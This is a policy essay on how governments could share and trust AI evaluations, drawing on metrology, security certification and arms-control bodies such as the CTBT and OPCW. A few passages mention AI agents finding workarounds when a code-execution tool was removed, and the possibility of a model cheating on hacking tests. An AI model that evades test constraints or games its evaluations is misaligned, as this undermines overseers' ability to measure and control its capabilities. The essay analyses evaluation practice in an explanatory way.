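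| Tools | One way of running code removed | No significant effect, because agents found workarounds |
| Temperature (randomness of output) | Raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | One model did much worse, the other changed little |

These results could make settings look less important than they are. The models were too weak to solve most of the harder tasks, so more time could not help them much. A stronger model might solve more of them with the extra time.

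The number of attempts mattered more. In the easier set of 79 tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 tasks, and the other model did so for 39. Their scores would therefore depend heavily on whether a single success counted as a pass. The scores became steadier over the first five attempts, and another five made them only slightly steadier.

The teams also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. The report also contains an error. Its detailed results show that Model E got worse as temperature rose, but its key findings and the shorter official account attribute this to Model F, so a tester who read only the summary would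 adjust the wrong model.

### Who ran the models

The exercises kept conditions consistent partly by letting the leading institutes do most of the testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined the published role of every member in all three exercises. The leading institutes ran the models each time and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya marked responses in Kiswahili in the second exercise and wrote ten fraud tasks for the third, but there is no record of it running a model in any exercise. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national income can't fully explain the division of work. The documents don't show whether either country wanted to do more.

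This arrangement removes many accidental differences, but also an independent check. If Singapore's software had marked a correct Kiswahili answer as wrong, Kenya could have spotted the error in the transcript but could not have shown that a different set-up would produce a different answer. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best able to notice this had little control over the grading tools. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

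Following this advice would help a shared body, because a government is more likely to accept an unwelcome result if its own testers can reproduce it. To reproduce results, Kenya would need computing power and staff as well as access. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published since the third, so the public evidence on how well members reproduce one another's results is getting old.

### What the Network has agreed and left open

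In February 2026 the Network set out eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should state their purpose before they start, then choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They should also check the test's quality, estimate the uncertainty, and report each evaluation separately. Officials without technical training should be able to understand the main findings. Tests should also take account of different languages and cultures.

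The members left five questions open: whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system as well as the model inside it.

The more specific guidance that followed in July, the Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, says that every model should always be scored the same way, but that prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. This would have helped in the 2024 pilot, where the teams optimised their prompts to different degrees. Evaluators should also improve their prompts on different tasks from those that produce the final score. Otherwise they may find a prompt that happens to suit those questions. They should record the exact model version, the hosting company,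 the settings and whether safeguards were on. They should also compare automated graders with human judgement on a representative sample.

The guidance does not cover tests of agents or safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, or the interpretation of results. Governments are most likely to disagree on these subjects. If American and European testers reached different conclusions about a model's ability to break into a hospital network, the guidance would help them compare prompts and logs, but not decide what makes a test of an agent valid.

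In July, three institutes published their own papers answering some of the open questions. Canada's paper favours openness about purpose and method, while withholding dangerous data and ways around safeguards. France's proposes starting with the decision a test is meant to inform, and running a cheap test before an expensive one. Singapore's describes how to test whole systems in realistic conditions. Individual members wrote these papers, so other governments have not committed to following them. AISI says members will work on agents next.

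### How national laboratories compare measurements

Metrology, the science of measurement, has an older way to check whether testers in different countries get consistent results. In October 1999, the directors of national measurement institutes from 38 countries signed a mutual recognition arrangement drawn up by the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM, from its French name). Mutual recognition means accepting another country's test results without repeating the test.

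The laboratories earn this trust through regular comparisons. They send the same object, such as a metal weight, from one laboratory to the next. Each one reports its measurement and uncertainty before seeing the others' results. The organisers then calculate a reference value and publish how far each laboratory's result was from it. Experts from other institutes also review each laboratory's procedures. A public database lists what each laboratory can measure and how precisely, so a laboratory may be recognised for mass but not for temperature. A laboratory that cannot explain a significant deviation has to withdraw the measurement service from the database or declare a larger uncertainty.

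A common formula shows whether two results agree:

E = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties, which are margins wide enough to include the true value about 95% of the time. If E is above 1 or below −1, the two results differ by more than the stated uncertainties can reasonably explain.

Suppose the two teams in the hacking dispute report 62% ± 8 points and 45% ± 9 points. The difference is 17 points, and the combined uncertainty is √(8² + 9²), or 12.04. E is 17 / 12.04 = 1.41, so the results disagree. They disagree even though their ranges, 54 to 70 and 36 to 54, touch, because the true value could be 54 only if both teams were wrong by their full margin, in opposite directions.

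The formula doesn't show which team is right, and it lets a team reach agreement by claiming a larger uncertainty. If the first team had claimed an uncertainty of 16 points, E would have fallen to 0.93 and the two results would have counted as agreeing. Measurement institutes discourage this by reviewing one another's claimed uncertainties and publishing them, since a laboratory with wide margins is less useful to its customers. An AI body would need similar reviews, especially if a government preferred agreement to an accurate answer.

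Narrow margins of error require many tasks. If every task is independent and the model tries each one once, measuring a score of 62% to within 8 points takes about 140 tasks. Halving the margin would take four times as many. The Network's guidance suggests, as a starting point, using only 20% to 30% of the tasks for the final score. That would leave 30 to 45 tasks from a set of 150, and 40 tasks would give a margin of about 15 points around a score of 50%.

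### Why AI tests fit this method imperfectly

The 2024 pilot shows that the formula can mislead badly when the margins omit a source of uncertainty. On the reading test, the American score was 82.7 ± 0.3 and the British score was 73.3 ± 0.4. Treating those margins as expanded uncertainties gives E = 18.8, a very large disagreement. But both teams may have correctly measured what they set out to measure. The margins evidently did not include the effect of choosing a different prompt.

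The pilot report also doesn't define its margins, so readers can't tell whether the American and British results on the maths problems clearly disagree. The results were 96.4 ± 0.5 and 94.8 ± 0.6. If these margins are expanded uncertainties, E is 2.05, which is a clear disagreement. If they are standard errors, which testers would normally double to get a 95% margin, E is 1.02, which is borderline.

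The formula also assumes that the two teams' errors are independent, but both institutes used the same questions. If those questions happened to suit the model, both scores would rise together. The gap between them would then be more certain than the formula suggests, so E could miss a real difference. The teams could avoid this by comparing their results question by question.

Errors in elicitation are harder to deal with because most of them make a model look less capable than it is. When laboratories weigh an object, their errors can go in either direction, so the average of many results is a sensible reference value. But if four teams find that a model scores 45% on a hacking test, and a fifth finds a better way to prompt it and gets 62%, the average of 48% is a poor estimate of the danger. The fifth result should count for more, provided that others can reproduce it and the model didn't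 cheat.

Testers in different countries may not be testing the same thing. A weight barely changes as it travels, but a developer can update a model between two tests, and hosting companies can run the same model with different settings. A body could ask the developer to freeze one version for all testers. Even then, hacking ability has no agreed unit like the kilogram, whose definition does not depend on any laboratory. Two teams could also get identical scores on tasks that are a poor measure of a model's ability to carry out real attacks.

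The comparisons would still be useful if national offices did them before a dispute. Once or twice a year, every office could test the same older open model and submit its score before seeing the others' scores. The body would learn which offices tend to report low scores when testing agents, and could help them improve or stop relying on them for that kind of test. When a new model arrived a few weeks before its launch, governments would already have evidence about how far to trust each office's results.

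### What security certificates recognise

Governments have tried mutual recognition for products much closer to AI, such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The Common Criteria are international rules for evaluating the security of these products. A company hires a licensed laboratory, a national authority checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, and the other countries in the arrangement recognise it. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the first version of the arrangement in 1998. Many other countries joined later, including some that accept other members' certificates but issue none themselves.

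An evaluation can reach one of seven levels of assurance, each requiring closer scrutiny than the last. Members originally recognised certificates up to level 4. But a company could largely write its own list of security claims, so two firewalls with level 4 certificates might have passed different tests. The higher levels also depended more on the skill and judgement of individual evaluators, which made results harder to reproduce.

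In September 2014 the members narrowed what they recognise automatically. After a three-year transition, an ordinary certificate counted only up to level 2. A certificate could still count up to level 4 if the evaluation followed a "collaborative protection profile", a common set of requirements and tests for one type of product. Governments, laboratories and companies write these profiles together. A company that wants recognition for a more demanding evaluation outside a profile has to persuade individual governments or rely on a smaller agreement. Under one such agreement, some European countries recognise much higher levels for smart cards, where their laboratories have long experience of the same kinds of attack.

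The members kept mutual recognition but limited its wider form to work that laboratories could do in much the same way. An AI body could apply the same principle from the start. Its members might all recognise scores from a fixed set of questions with a fixed marking rule. For a test in which experts spend weeks trying to defeat a model's safeguards, recognition could begin with the few offices that had reproduced one another's findings. Other offices could join once they had shown they could do the same.

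If countries did not broadly recognize each other's test results, developers might face several expert tests of the same model, and countries without experts would have to choose whose results to believe. Broad recognition would avoid both problems, but a dangerous model passed by one weak laboratory could then enter every member's market. Developers would also have a reason to look for that laboratory and take their models there first.

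Each security certificate also covers only a particular version of a product in a particular configuration, which would be a bigger problem for AI. Microsoft released Windows 2000 in February 2000 and received its Common Criteria certificate in October 2002, a year after its successor, Windows XP, went on sale. A model can change several times in that period, and even a small update may weaken a safeguard. A shared body could require a short repeat test after every update and a full one after any change to the model's training or tools. It would also need to set an expiry date for each recognised result, because testers may find better ways to bring out a model's abilities even if the developer never changes it.

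## Separating test findings from political decisions

Governments can agree that a test result is accurate and still disagree about who should act on it. Suppose a shared evaluation body finds that a model can complete 62% of a set of hacking tasks. The body could publish only that figure, add an explanation of what it means, or order the developer to withhold the model.

| What the body does | What it might announce | What governments still decide |
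|---|---|---|
| Reports data | The model completed 62% of the tasks, with 20 attempts at each | What the figure means and whether to act |
| Draws a technical conclusion | The model can break into a typical hospital network without human help | Whether that is too dangerous, and whether to act |
| Orders a consequence | The developer must not release the model | Whether to enforce the order |

Each step gives the body more influence over what happens, so a government that dislikes the result has more reason to attack the body. Arms control bodies have had very different powers, and governments have put several of them under heavy pressure.

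### Practising before there was a treaty

In the 1950s, scientists often could not tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and governments' estimates tended to suit their policies. After an underground test in Nevada in September 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission, which built the country's nuclear weapons, announced that instruments had detected the explosion no more than 400 km away. Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, recalls that the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km after an outcry from scientists. At talks in Geneva in July 1958, Soviet experts estimated that 20 unexplained tremors a year would need an inspection on the ground, while American experts estimated 100. The Soviet Union wanted few foreign inspectors on its territory, but the science was also uncertain enough to allow an honest disagreement.

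After another meeting in 1973, the Swedish researchers Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman decided that occasional meetings would never settle such questions, and they wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts, and asked it to design an international monitoring system. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War, and a Chinese expert was taking part by 1986. The group worked by consensus and ran three large trials.

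| Trial | Scale | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries, with data centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington | Rival countries could exchange measurements in an agreed format |
| 1991 | Similar, with a fourth centre in Canberra | Email worked better than telex, and four centres' results were hard to reconcile |
| 1995 to 2000 | 60 countries and 133 seismic stations, with one centre near Washington | One centre could publish a reliable list of events almost every day |

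North and Stead report in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that the second trial persuaded the group to use a single centre. Visitors from more than 30 countries helped develop, run and evaluate the centre, so no government had to rely solely on American analysts for the results. In 1996 two teams analysed the same data independently, and their lists differed mainly over events that were barely strong enough to detect.

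Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, writes in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013) that governments did not treat the work as a commitment to negotiate, which presumably made it easier to join. Most of the data came from earthquakes, so no country risked an accusation while the experts learned to work together. The group also had only two chairmen in 20 years. When treaty negotiations began in 1994, its design for the seismic network was largely ready.

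Dahlman has a stake in his own group's success, and the trials don't fully explain it. North and Stead note that rapid political changes removed long-standing objections to exchanging continuous data in real time. But later evidence supports the science. Norway had run a large seismic station since the Cold War, and PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that when researchers eventually compared the station's records with American and Soviet lists of tests, they found it had recorded every test.

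The Network's three joint exercises resemble the early trials of the Group of Scientific Experts, because members tested open models without judging any company. The biggest difference is that the Group included the governments most likely to accuse one another later, whereas China is outside the Network. A technical group that included Chinese testers could start with old open models and harmless tasks, and its members would not have to promise a treaty. It would have to work faster than the Group did, because AI models change much more in 20 years than earthquakes do.

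### A data centre that does not name explosions

The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) bans all nuclear explosions and sets up a network of stations to detect them. Countries own and operate the stations on their territory, but the data go to an international centre in Vienna, with checks to show that nobody has altered them. Every member can access all the data, raw and processed.

Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, member states make the "final judgements" about what an event was, and the centre does not announce that a country has tested a bomb. The centre filters out events that look natural or come from non-nuclear activity such as mining. For each event, it publishes a number showing how far the event meets the filter's criteria. Any member can also have the centre apply that member's own criteria to the same data at no charge.

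A country with no seismologists gains little from equal access, so the treaty also lets members ask the centre's experts to analyse a particular event, usually for free. The analysis formally belongs to the country that requested it, but every member can read it.

A member that suspects a secret test can request an on-site inspection. It may base the request on the shared data, on its own satellites and other lawful national monitoring, or on both. The accused country has up to 72 hours to explain, and the Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of the request. At least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The two countries in the dispute may join the discussion but not vote, and none of their nationals may serve on the inspection team.

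Supporters need 30 Council votes to start an inspection. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days of that vote, and the inspection continues unless opponents win 26 votes, a majority of the whole Council, to end it. *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (Peace and Health Blog, 2026) explains that the inspectors report facts and the Council decides whether to do anything further.

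The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger formal rule. One member can demand an inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council votes against it within 12 hours. But no government made such a demand in the convention's first 25 years, and a rule that makes inspections hard to block achieves little if governments are unwilling to accuse one another.

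Nobody knows how the test-ban rule would work either. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* describes more than a decade of obstacles to bringing the treaty into force. The treaty still lacks required ratifications, including that of the United States, so no Council has voted on an inspection. The monitoring network operates anyway and detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. Those cases were politically easy because North Korea had already claimed responsibility.

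### Pressure on the chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, came under political attack long before it had the power to assign blame for chemical weapons use. In March 2002 the United States, one of its largest funders, asked its Executive Council to call for the resignation of the director-general, José Bustani. Members had reappointed him by acclamation less than two years earlier. The motion failed because it needed the support of two-thirds of the whole Council and received 17 votes to 5, with 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special session of all members, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

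American officials accused Bustani of poor financial management and of destroying staff morale. He has said they wanted him gone because he was trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent inspectors there and weakened the case for war. He took his dismissal to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies.

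The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* set aside Bustani's dismissal in July 2003 without deciding whether the American complaints were true. The judges held that members could not remove the head of an organisation whenever they liked, because this would leave officials "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". Members might be able to dismiss a director-general for grave misconduct, but only after an independent and impartial body had heard his defence. The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost salary and €50,000 in moral damages.

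The ruling came almost 15 months after Bustani's dismissal, too late to protect the organisation's independence. He did not ask for his job back, and a successor already held it. The convention contained the usual safeguards, including a fixed term and a ban on taking instructions from governments, but it had no procedure for dismissal. An AI body's charter could include one, and keep the director in office until an independent panel has heard the case. A government could still threaten to stop funding the body, as Bustani said the United States had done.

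### The power to name a culprit

For most of its history, the OPCW could determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who (UN News, 2018). In 2015, during the war in Syria, the UN Security Council gave a joint OPCW-UN team the job of identifying those responsible, and the team blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, reports that Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in November 2017, after the team had blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

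Britain and 30 other countries then proposed giving the OPCW itself that power. Members agreed on 27 June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*. The opponents included China, India, Iran, Russia, South Africa and Syria. The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the text they voted on, told OPCW staff to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria and report to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, but it did not let the staff punish anyone.

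Russia argued that only the Security Council can take coercive measures against a state, and that assigning blame is an essential part of doing so. Iran objected that the convention gave the staff no role in assigning blame. Supporters thought this role was within the convention's scope, because a ban means little if nobody may say who broke it. Russia had an interest in keeping the question in the Security Council, where it has a veto. Its legal argument still deserves an answer, since a majority had widened the staff's powers without amending the treaty. Members of an AI body could avoid the same dispute by specifying in the charter what its conclusions may cover.

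The dispute soon spread to the OPCW's budget. In October 2018, a draft budget that included the new attribution work received 27 votes in the 41-member Council, one short of two-thirds. The full membership passed it in November by 99 to 27. That month's conference to review the convention ended without an agreed final document, although Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*, considered the funding for attribution a notable gain. Russia compared the OPCW to a sinking ship (Newstalk, 2018).

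The OPCW was already a target before the new power made it a bigger one. In April 2018, two months before the vote, the Dutch authorities expelled Russian military intelligence officers whom they had caught preparing to hack its network from nearby. At the time, the OPCW could report only whether someone had used a chemical weapon, not who had used it.

### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018 an attack killed 43 people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and fired missiles at Syrian targets a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the site. Any finding the inspectors made would then either support or embarrass three powerful OPCW members.

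In their final report in March 2019, the inspectors concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. They did not name anyone, but two gas cylinders lay at the scene, and only the government had aircraft. If the cylinders had fallen from the air, the government was responsible, but if someone had placed them there by hand, the rebels might have staged the attack. Any finding about how the cylinders arrived therefore also determined who was to blame, so keeping blame out of the mandate gave the inspectors little protection.

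Two former OPCW inspectors disputed the finding. In an engineering assessment leaked in May 2019, one of them judged it more likely that people had placed the cylinders by hand. Other leaked documents showed that toxicologists consulted in June 2018 had doubted that chlorine explained the victims' symptoms, and that an early draft had been more cautious than later versions. The critics said that managers had suppressed these doubts and sidelined most of the team that went to Douma. Bustani supported their call for an open hearing. In October 2020 Russia invited him to speak to the Security Council, but Western members voted to prevent it.

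The OPCW replied in February 2020 that the first inspector had never belonged to the fact-finding team, and that the second had left in August 2018, before most of the analysis was done. Its director-general said that both had broken confidentiality rules and had not seen all the evidence. In January 2023 the unit created after the 2018 vote published its own investigation. The unit considered and rejected the explanation that rebels had staged the attack, and found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. Syria and Russia rejected the report.

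The second investigation strengthens the official account because it collected new evidence and tested the critics' main alternative. It is weaker than a fully independent check because the same organisation carried out both investigations. Whoever is right about the cylinders, the OPCW handled the disagreement badly. The ozone treaty's technical panel must include minority views in its reports. If the Douma report had included the engineer's argument and the team's answer to it, readers could have compared them in 2019, and the leak would have revealed much less. An AI body could let any tester attach a signed dissent to its report, with dangerous details removed.

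### Intelligence work inside UNSCOM

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had a more serious problem with its own members. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and kept paying them. It also needed those governments' intelligence, because Iraq was hiding documents and equipment. In 1996 its inspectors began using equipment and help from several countries to intercept Iraqi communications.

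In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used these operations for its own purposes and had hidden listening devices in UNSCOM's monitoring equipment without the commission's knowledge. The devices could pick up Iraqi military messages that had nothing to do with banned weapons. American officials said they had been helping UNSCOM do its job, and its chairman, Richard Butler, denied letting anyone use it to spy. The United States and Britain had already bombed Iraq in December 1998, and some of the targets were security units that inspectors had investigated.

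UNSCOM's inspectors left just before the bombing and never returned. The spying was only part of the reason. Iraq had obstructed them for years and had stopped cooperating months earlier. But reports of the spying made Iraq's old accusation credible, and countries such as Russia could now oppose UNSCOM without defending Iraqi weapons.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM, its weapons inspection body for Iraq, with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees on UN salaries. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted on giving them none in return. His inspectors went to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 anyway, and American investigators later found no stockpiles either. The commission had been more accurate than the governments that overruled it. Its independence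 protected the quality of its findings but gave it no control over what governments did with them.

### AI tests that not every government can see

Records of AI tests are harder to share than seismic data because they can be dangerous in themselves. A record of a tremor doesn't help anyone build a bomb, but if a model explains how to make a nerve agent, the full answer is both the best evidence of the danger and a set of instructions. Some tests also require a model's weights, for example to find out how little extra training would remove its safeguards, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

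| Arrangement | Who sees the secret material | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access | Every member government | Nobody has to trust another government's account | Every extra copy is another chance of a leak |
| Tiered access | Only governments with suitable security or legal permission | Fewer leaks | The others must trust those governments |
| Joint team | A few experts from several countries, working in one place | Weights and test tasks stay where they are | Experts may report to their governments |

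Equal access to model weights would be reckless. If ten governments each held a copy with a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), assuming the thefts were independent. Equal access to questions about nuclear weapons could also be illegal, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others make them.

Under tiered access, the top tier would probably consist of governments that host developers or have large intelligence services. The American benchmark for hacking belongs to the NSA, which also breaks into foreign networks. If American officials said that an American model had passed a test but could not describe the test to other members, Kenya or France would have to rely on a government with an interest in the result. Britain might know more, since it shares many secrets with the United States,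 but its agreement would not reassure a country outside that relationship.

Testing a model's hacking ability would also recreate UNSCOM's problem. A strong model may discover an unknown flaw in software that hospitals and governments use around the world. An official who learns of the flaw during the test could pass it to an intelligence agency, which might prefer to exploit it secretly rather than have it fixed. A shared body should therefore report every such flaw to the software's maker immediately, before sending the test record to any government. An official could still tell an agency about the flaw, but the agency would have less time to exploit it.

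A joint team is the best of the three for the secret part of a test. The experts could work on the developer's premises, so the weights never leave. The developer would give them a digital fingerprint of the weights, which changes if anyone alters the model, so the experts could later check that the company is selling the version they tested. As in Blix's commission, the body should employ the experts itself and pay them for several years. Borrowed officials are cheaper and easier to find, but they have to think about their next job at home. The test-ban rule against inspectors from the countries in dispute would be harder to copy, because excluding Americans from tests of American models would remove many of the people who know how to run those tests. A team could include Americans as long as they were a minority and did not write the conclusions alone.

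Technology might reduce the need for trust. Dahlman mentions a British-Norwegian project on checking that a country has dismantled a nuclear warhead without revealing the warhead's design. The project uses an "information barrier", which measures an object but displays only whether the object meets the agreed description. Similarly, a developer could load its model's weights, and testers their secret tasks, onto a sealed computer that releases only the score. Both sides would have to trust the computer. The testers would also lose the record of each attempt, so they could not tell whether the model failed because it lacked the skill or because a file was missing.

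Some classified tests would remain closed to any joint team. Under the test-ban treaty, a government can use its own intelligence to support a request for an inspection, but an international team carries out the inspection. Similarly, a secret American result could oblige the AI body to run a shared test quickly, but could not justify a restriction by itself. The shared test might miss the danger that the secret one had found, but a host government convinced of the danger could still restrict the model under its own law.

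Whatever happens in the secret part, every member should receive the same report on the same day. It should include the scores, the number of attempts, the margin of error, what the team could not examine, and any dissent. The body should also publish which governments saw which secret material, so that members at least know which governments have information they lack.

### Where findings could end and judgements begin

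A danger threshold depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, so governments should set it before the test. The testers would then apply the governments' judgement rather than make their own.

This separation is less complete than it appears if a restriction follows automatically from a test result. If the threshold is 50%, for example, a tester who reports 51% stops a launch that a result of 49% would have allowed, so both the developer and its host government will concentrate their pressure on the testers. The Douma inspectors were in a similar position. The body can protect its testers by publishing the method and scoring rules before testing begins, which prevents anyone from changing the analysis after seeing whether the result crosses the threshold.

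The body could instead avoid a common threshold, as the test-ban data centre does when it applies each country's criteria to the same data. Suppose a model completes 45% of the tasks with five attempts at each, and 62% with twenty. One government worries about casual criminals and sets its limit at 50% with five attempts, so the model passes. Another worries about patient professionals and sets the same limit with twenty attempts, so the model fails. The governments still reach opposite verdicts, and the developer has to deal with both. But they now disagree openly about which attackers matter, and neither can accuse the other of running a bad test.

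Reporting scores without interpreting them would be a sensible start, because governments could join without giving up any decision. But it would not be enough for countries that lack experts. Most ministers would not know what to make of a score of 62%, and if the body doesn't interpret it, they will turn to a powerful ally or to the developer. The body should therefore go on to draw technical conclusions, within limits set by its charter.

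The limits on what testers may claim could depend on the kind of evidence each claim needs. "The model broke into this simulated network in 14 of 20 attempts" is a finding. "A person with no training could use it to break into real hospitals" is also a factual claim, but it depends on assumptions about criminals and hospitals' defences. A separate panel could make such estimates and publish its assumptions, so that a mistake about hospitals would not discredit the test. "The model is too dangerous to sell" is a judgement about acceptable risk, which governments should make. Testers should also avoid calling a model "safe", since that implies the same kind of judgement.

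People will still argue about claims that fall between a test finding and a political decision. If the panel says that hospital attacks are "likely", someone has to decide how much evidence justifies the word. The OPCW's "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than criminal courts use, and critics can use that difference to attack its reports. Governments could choose the standard for each kind of announcement in advance. They might accept a fairly low standard for a warning to hospitals and require a higher one for a long ban on a product.

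Clearing a model is usually less contentious than declaring one dangerous, which is another reason to copy the test-ban centre's filter. The body could announce which models fall well below every member's threshold and pass the rest, with full data, to governments. Most models would then never reach a political committee. The filter would need regular checks, because a dangerous model cleared by mistake would receive little further attention.

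The people who test a model should not be the ones who order restrictions on it. In an emergency, a small committee of officials could impose a restriction at once, and the member governments could vote within days on whether to continue it. If they copied the test-ban treaty's proportion, six of the ten governments would have to vote in favor, so an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against. The seven governments without frontier developers could then outvote the three that host them. They would still need a host's cooperation to stop a release on its territory, but they could keep the model out of their own markets while the dispute continued. They would base that decision on the same test report that the host had received.

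## The bodies now proposed for AI and the consent each would need

Governments must agree to set up an international team of testers before it can give them all the same report. Researchers have published plans for such institutions since 2023, and in 2026 heads of government began asking for one. A government deciding whether to join would want to know who else belongs, who votes, which decisions bind it, whom the body must consult, and how it could object or leave.

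The table compares three models on these questions. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation in 2023. Politicians and AI executives have suggested copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 and inspects nuclear facilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the most dangerous AI development.

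| Question | International AI Organisation | IAEA | Draft superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs? | Governments | About 180 governments | Any government that joins |
| Who decides? | The organisation certifies countries, and each government decides whether to restrict trade | A board of 35 governments, usually by simple majority | The United States and China at first, each with a veto |
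| What binds? | Standards that governments write into their own laws | Each country's own inspection agreement | Limits on training, chips and research |
| Who is consulted? | Developers, through their national regulators | Companies, mainly through their governments | Governments that the two leaders invite |
| How can a member object or leave? | It can go uncertified and risk losing trade | It can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice | Only the leaders can block a decision, and a country outside the agreement may not run large numbers of AI chips |

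### Developers and evaluators in one organisation

A shared body could also start without governments as members. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed an organisation of developers and outside evaluators that would coordinate tests and produce standards. They identified only six outside groups that publicly evaluated frontier models for large-scale risks. Those working with the leading developers seemed to study only extreme dangers and neglect risks such as damage to financial systems or supply chains.

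The consortium would also reduce the number of relationships needed. If five developers, six evaluators and ten governments each dealt directly with everyone in the other two groups, they would need 140 relationships, compared with 21 if each dealt only with the consortium.

A consortium is the easiest design to start, because companies and charities can sign a membership agreement without parliamentary approval. But no government would have to accept its results, and a developer could leave after a bad result. The Standards Authority that three American developers are planning has the same weaknesses, though either body could still supply governments with tested methods.

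### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would check governments and leave companies to their national regulators. It would set minimum standards for how countries regulate civilian AI, and certify those that have suitable laws and enforce them. Members would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised AI chips.

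Aviation already works partly like this, since other governments may restrict a country's flights after a bad ICAO audit. A developer would never have to show its model to a foreign official, which should make the plan more acceptable to host governments. But a certificate would cover the regulator, not the model. A country with good laws and careful inspectors could still miss a dangerous model, and no other government would have tested it.

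The trade restrictions would also work best against the countries that matter least to frontier AI. If the standard required testing before release, the United States would fail under its present rules, because the June 2026 executive order keeps testing voluntary. Other members would then have to stop buying goods and services that rely on American AI, which by now could include their own banks' software. If Kenya failed, American companies would barely notice the loss of trade. The plan therefore needs the consent of the main host governments before it can put pressure on anyone else.

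### Copying the nuclear inspectors

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An international authority would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, test whether it met safety standards, and restrict its use if necessary. They wanted the authority to leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. In June UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke favourably of the idea but noted that only member states could create such an agency.

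An AI body could adopt some features of the IAEA. The IAEA's board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, while the full membership elects 22 of the 35 board members, so leading countries have a guaranteed voice without a majority. The agency also helps member countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation, in return for accepting inspectors.

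Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, argued in 2023 that the IAEA might be a poor template for AI. The most obvious problem is that an AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, and its size does not reveal what it can do. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, by contrast, and they treat 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Chips are easier to count than models, since frontier developers need thousands of them and few factories make them, but a count shows only how much computing a country could do.

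Nuclear inspectors also needed decades to get the powers they have. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq hid a weapons programme from them, partly at a site they regularly visited. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a new agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each country has to accept it separately. Iran signed it and began applying it in 2003. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, and Iran stopped applying the agreement. Its older, narrower inspection agreement remained in force, so inspectors kept some of their access. An AI body could likewise put its strictest tests in a separate agreement, so that an angry member could withdraw from those tests without leaving the body.

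Countries without nuclear weapons also object that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep theirs and forbids other members to acquire any. An AI treaty that froze today's ranking would put the United States and China in a similar position to those five. Other countries would be harder to persuade this time, because nearly all countries want better AI, whereas most do not want nuclear weapons.

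### A draft treaty led by two governments

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that superintelligence built with current methods could wipe out humanity. Their draft covers much more than testing, but it is unusually precise about who decides.
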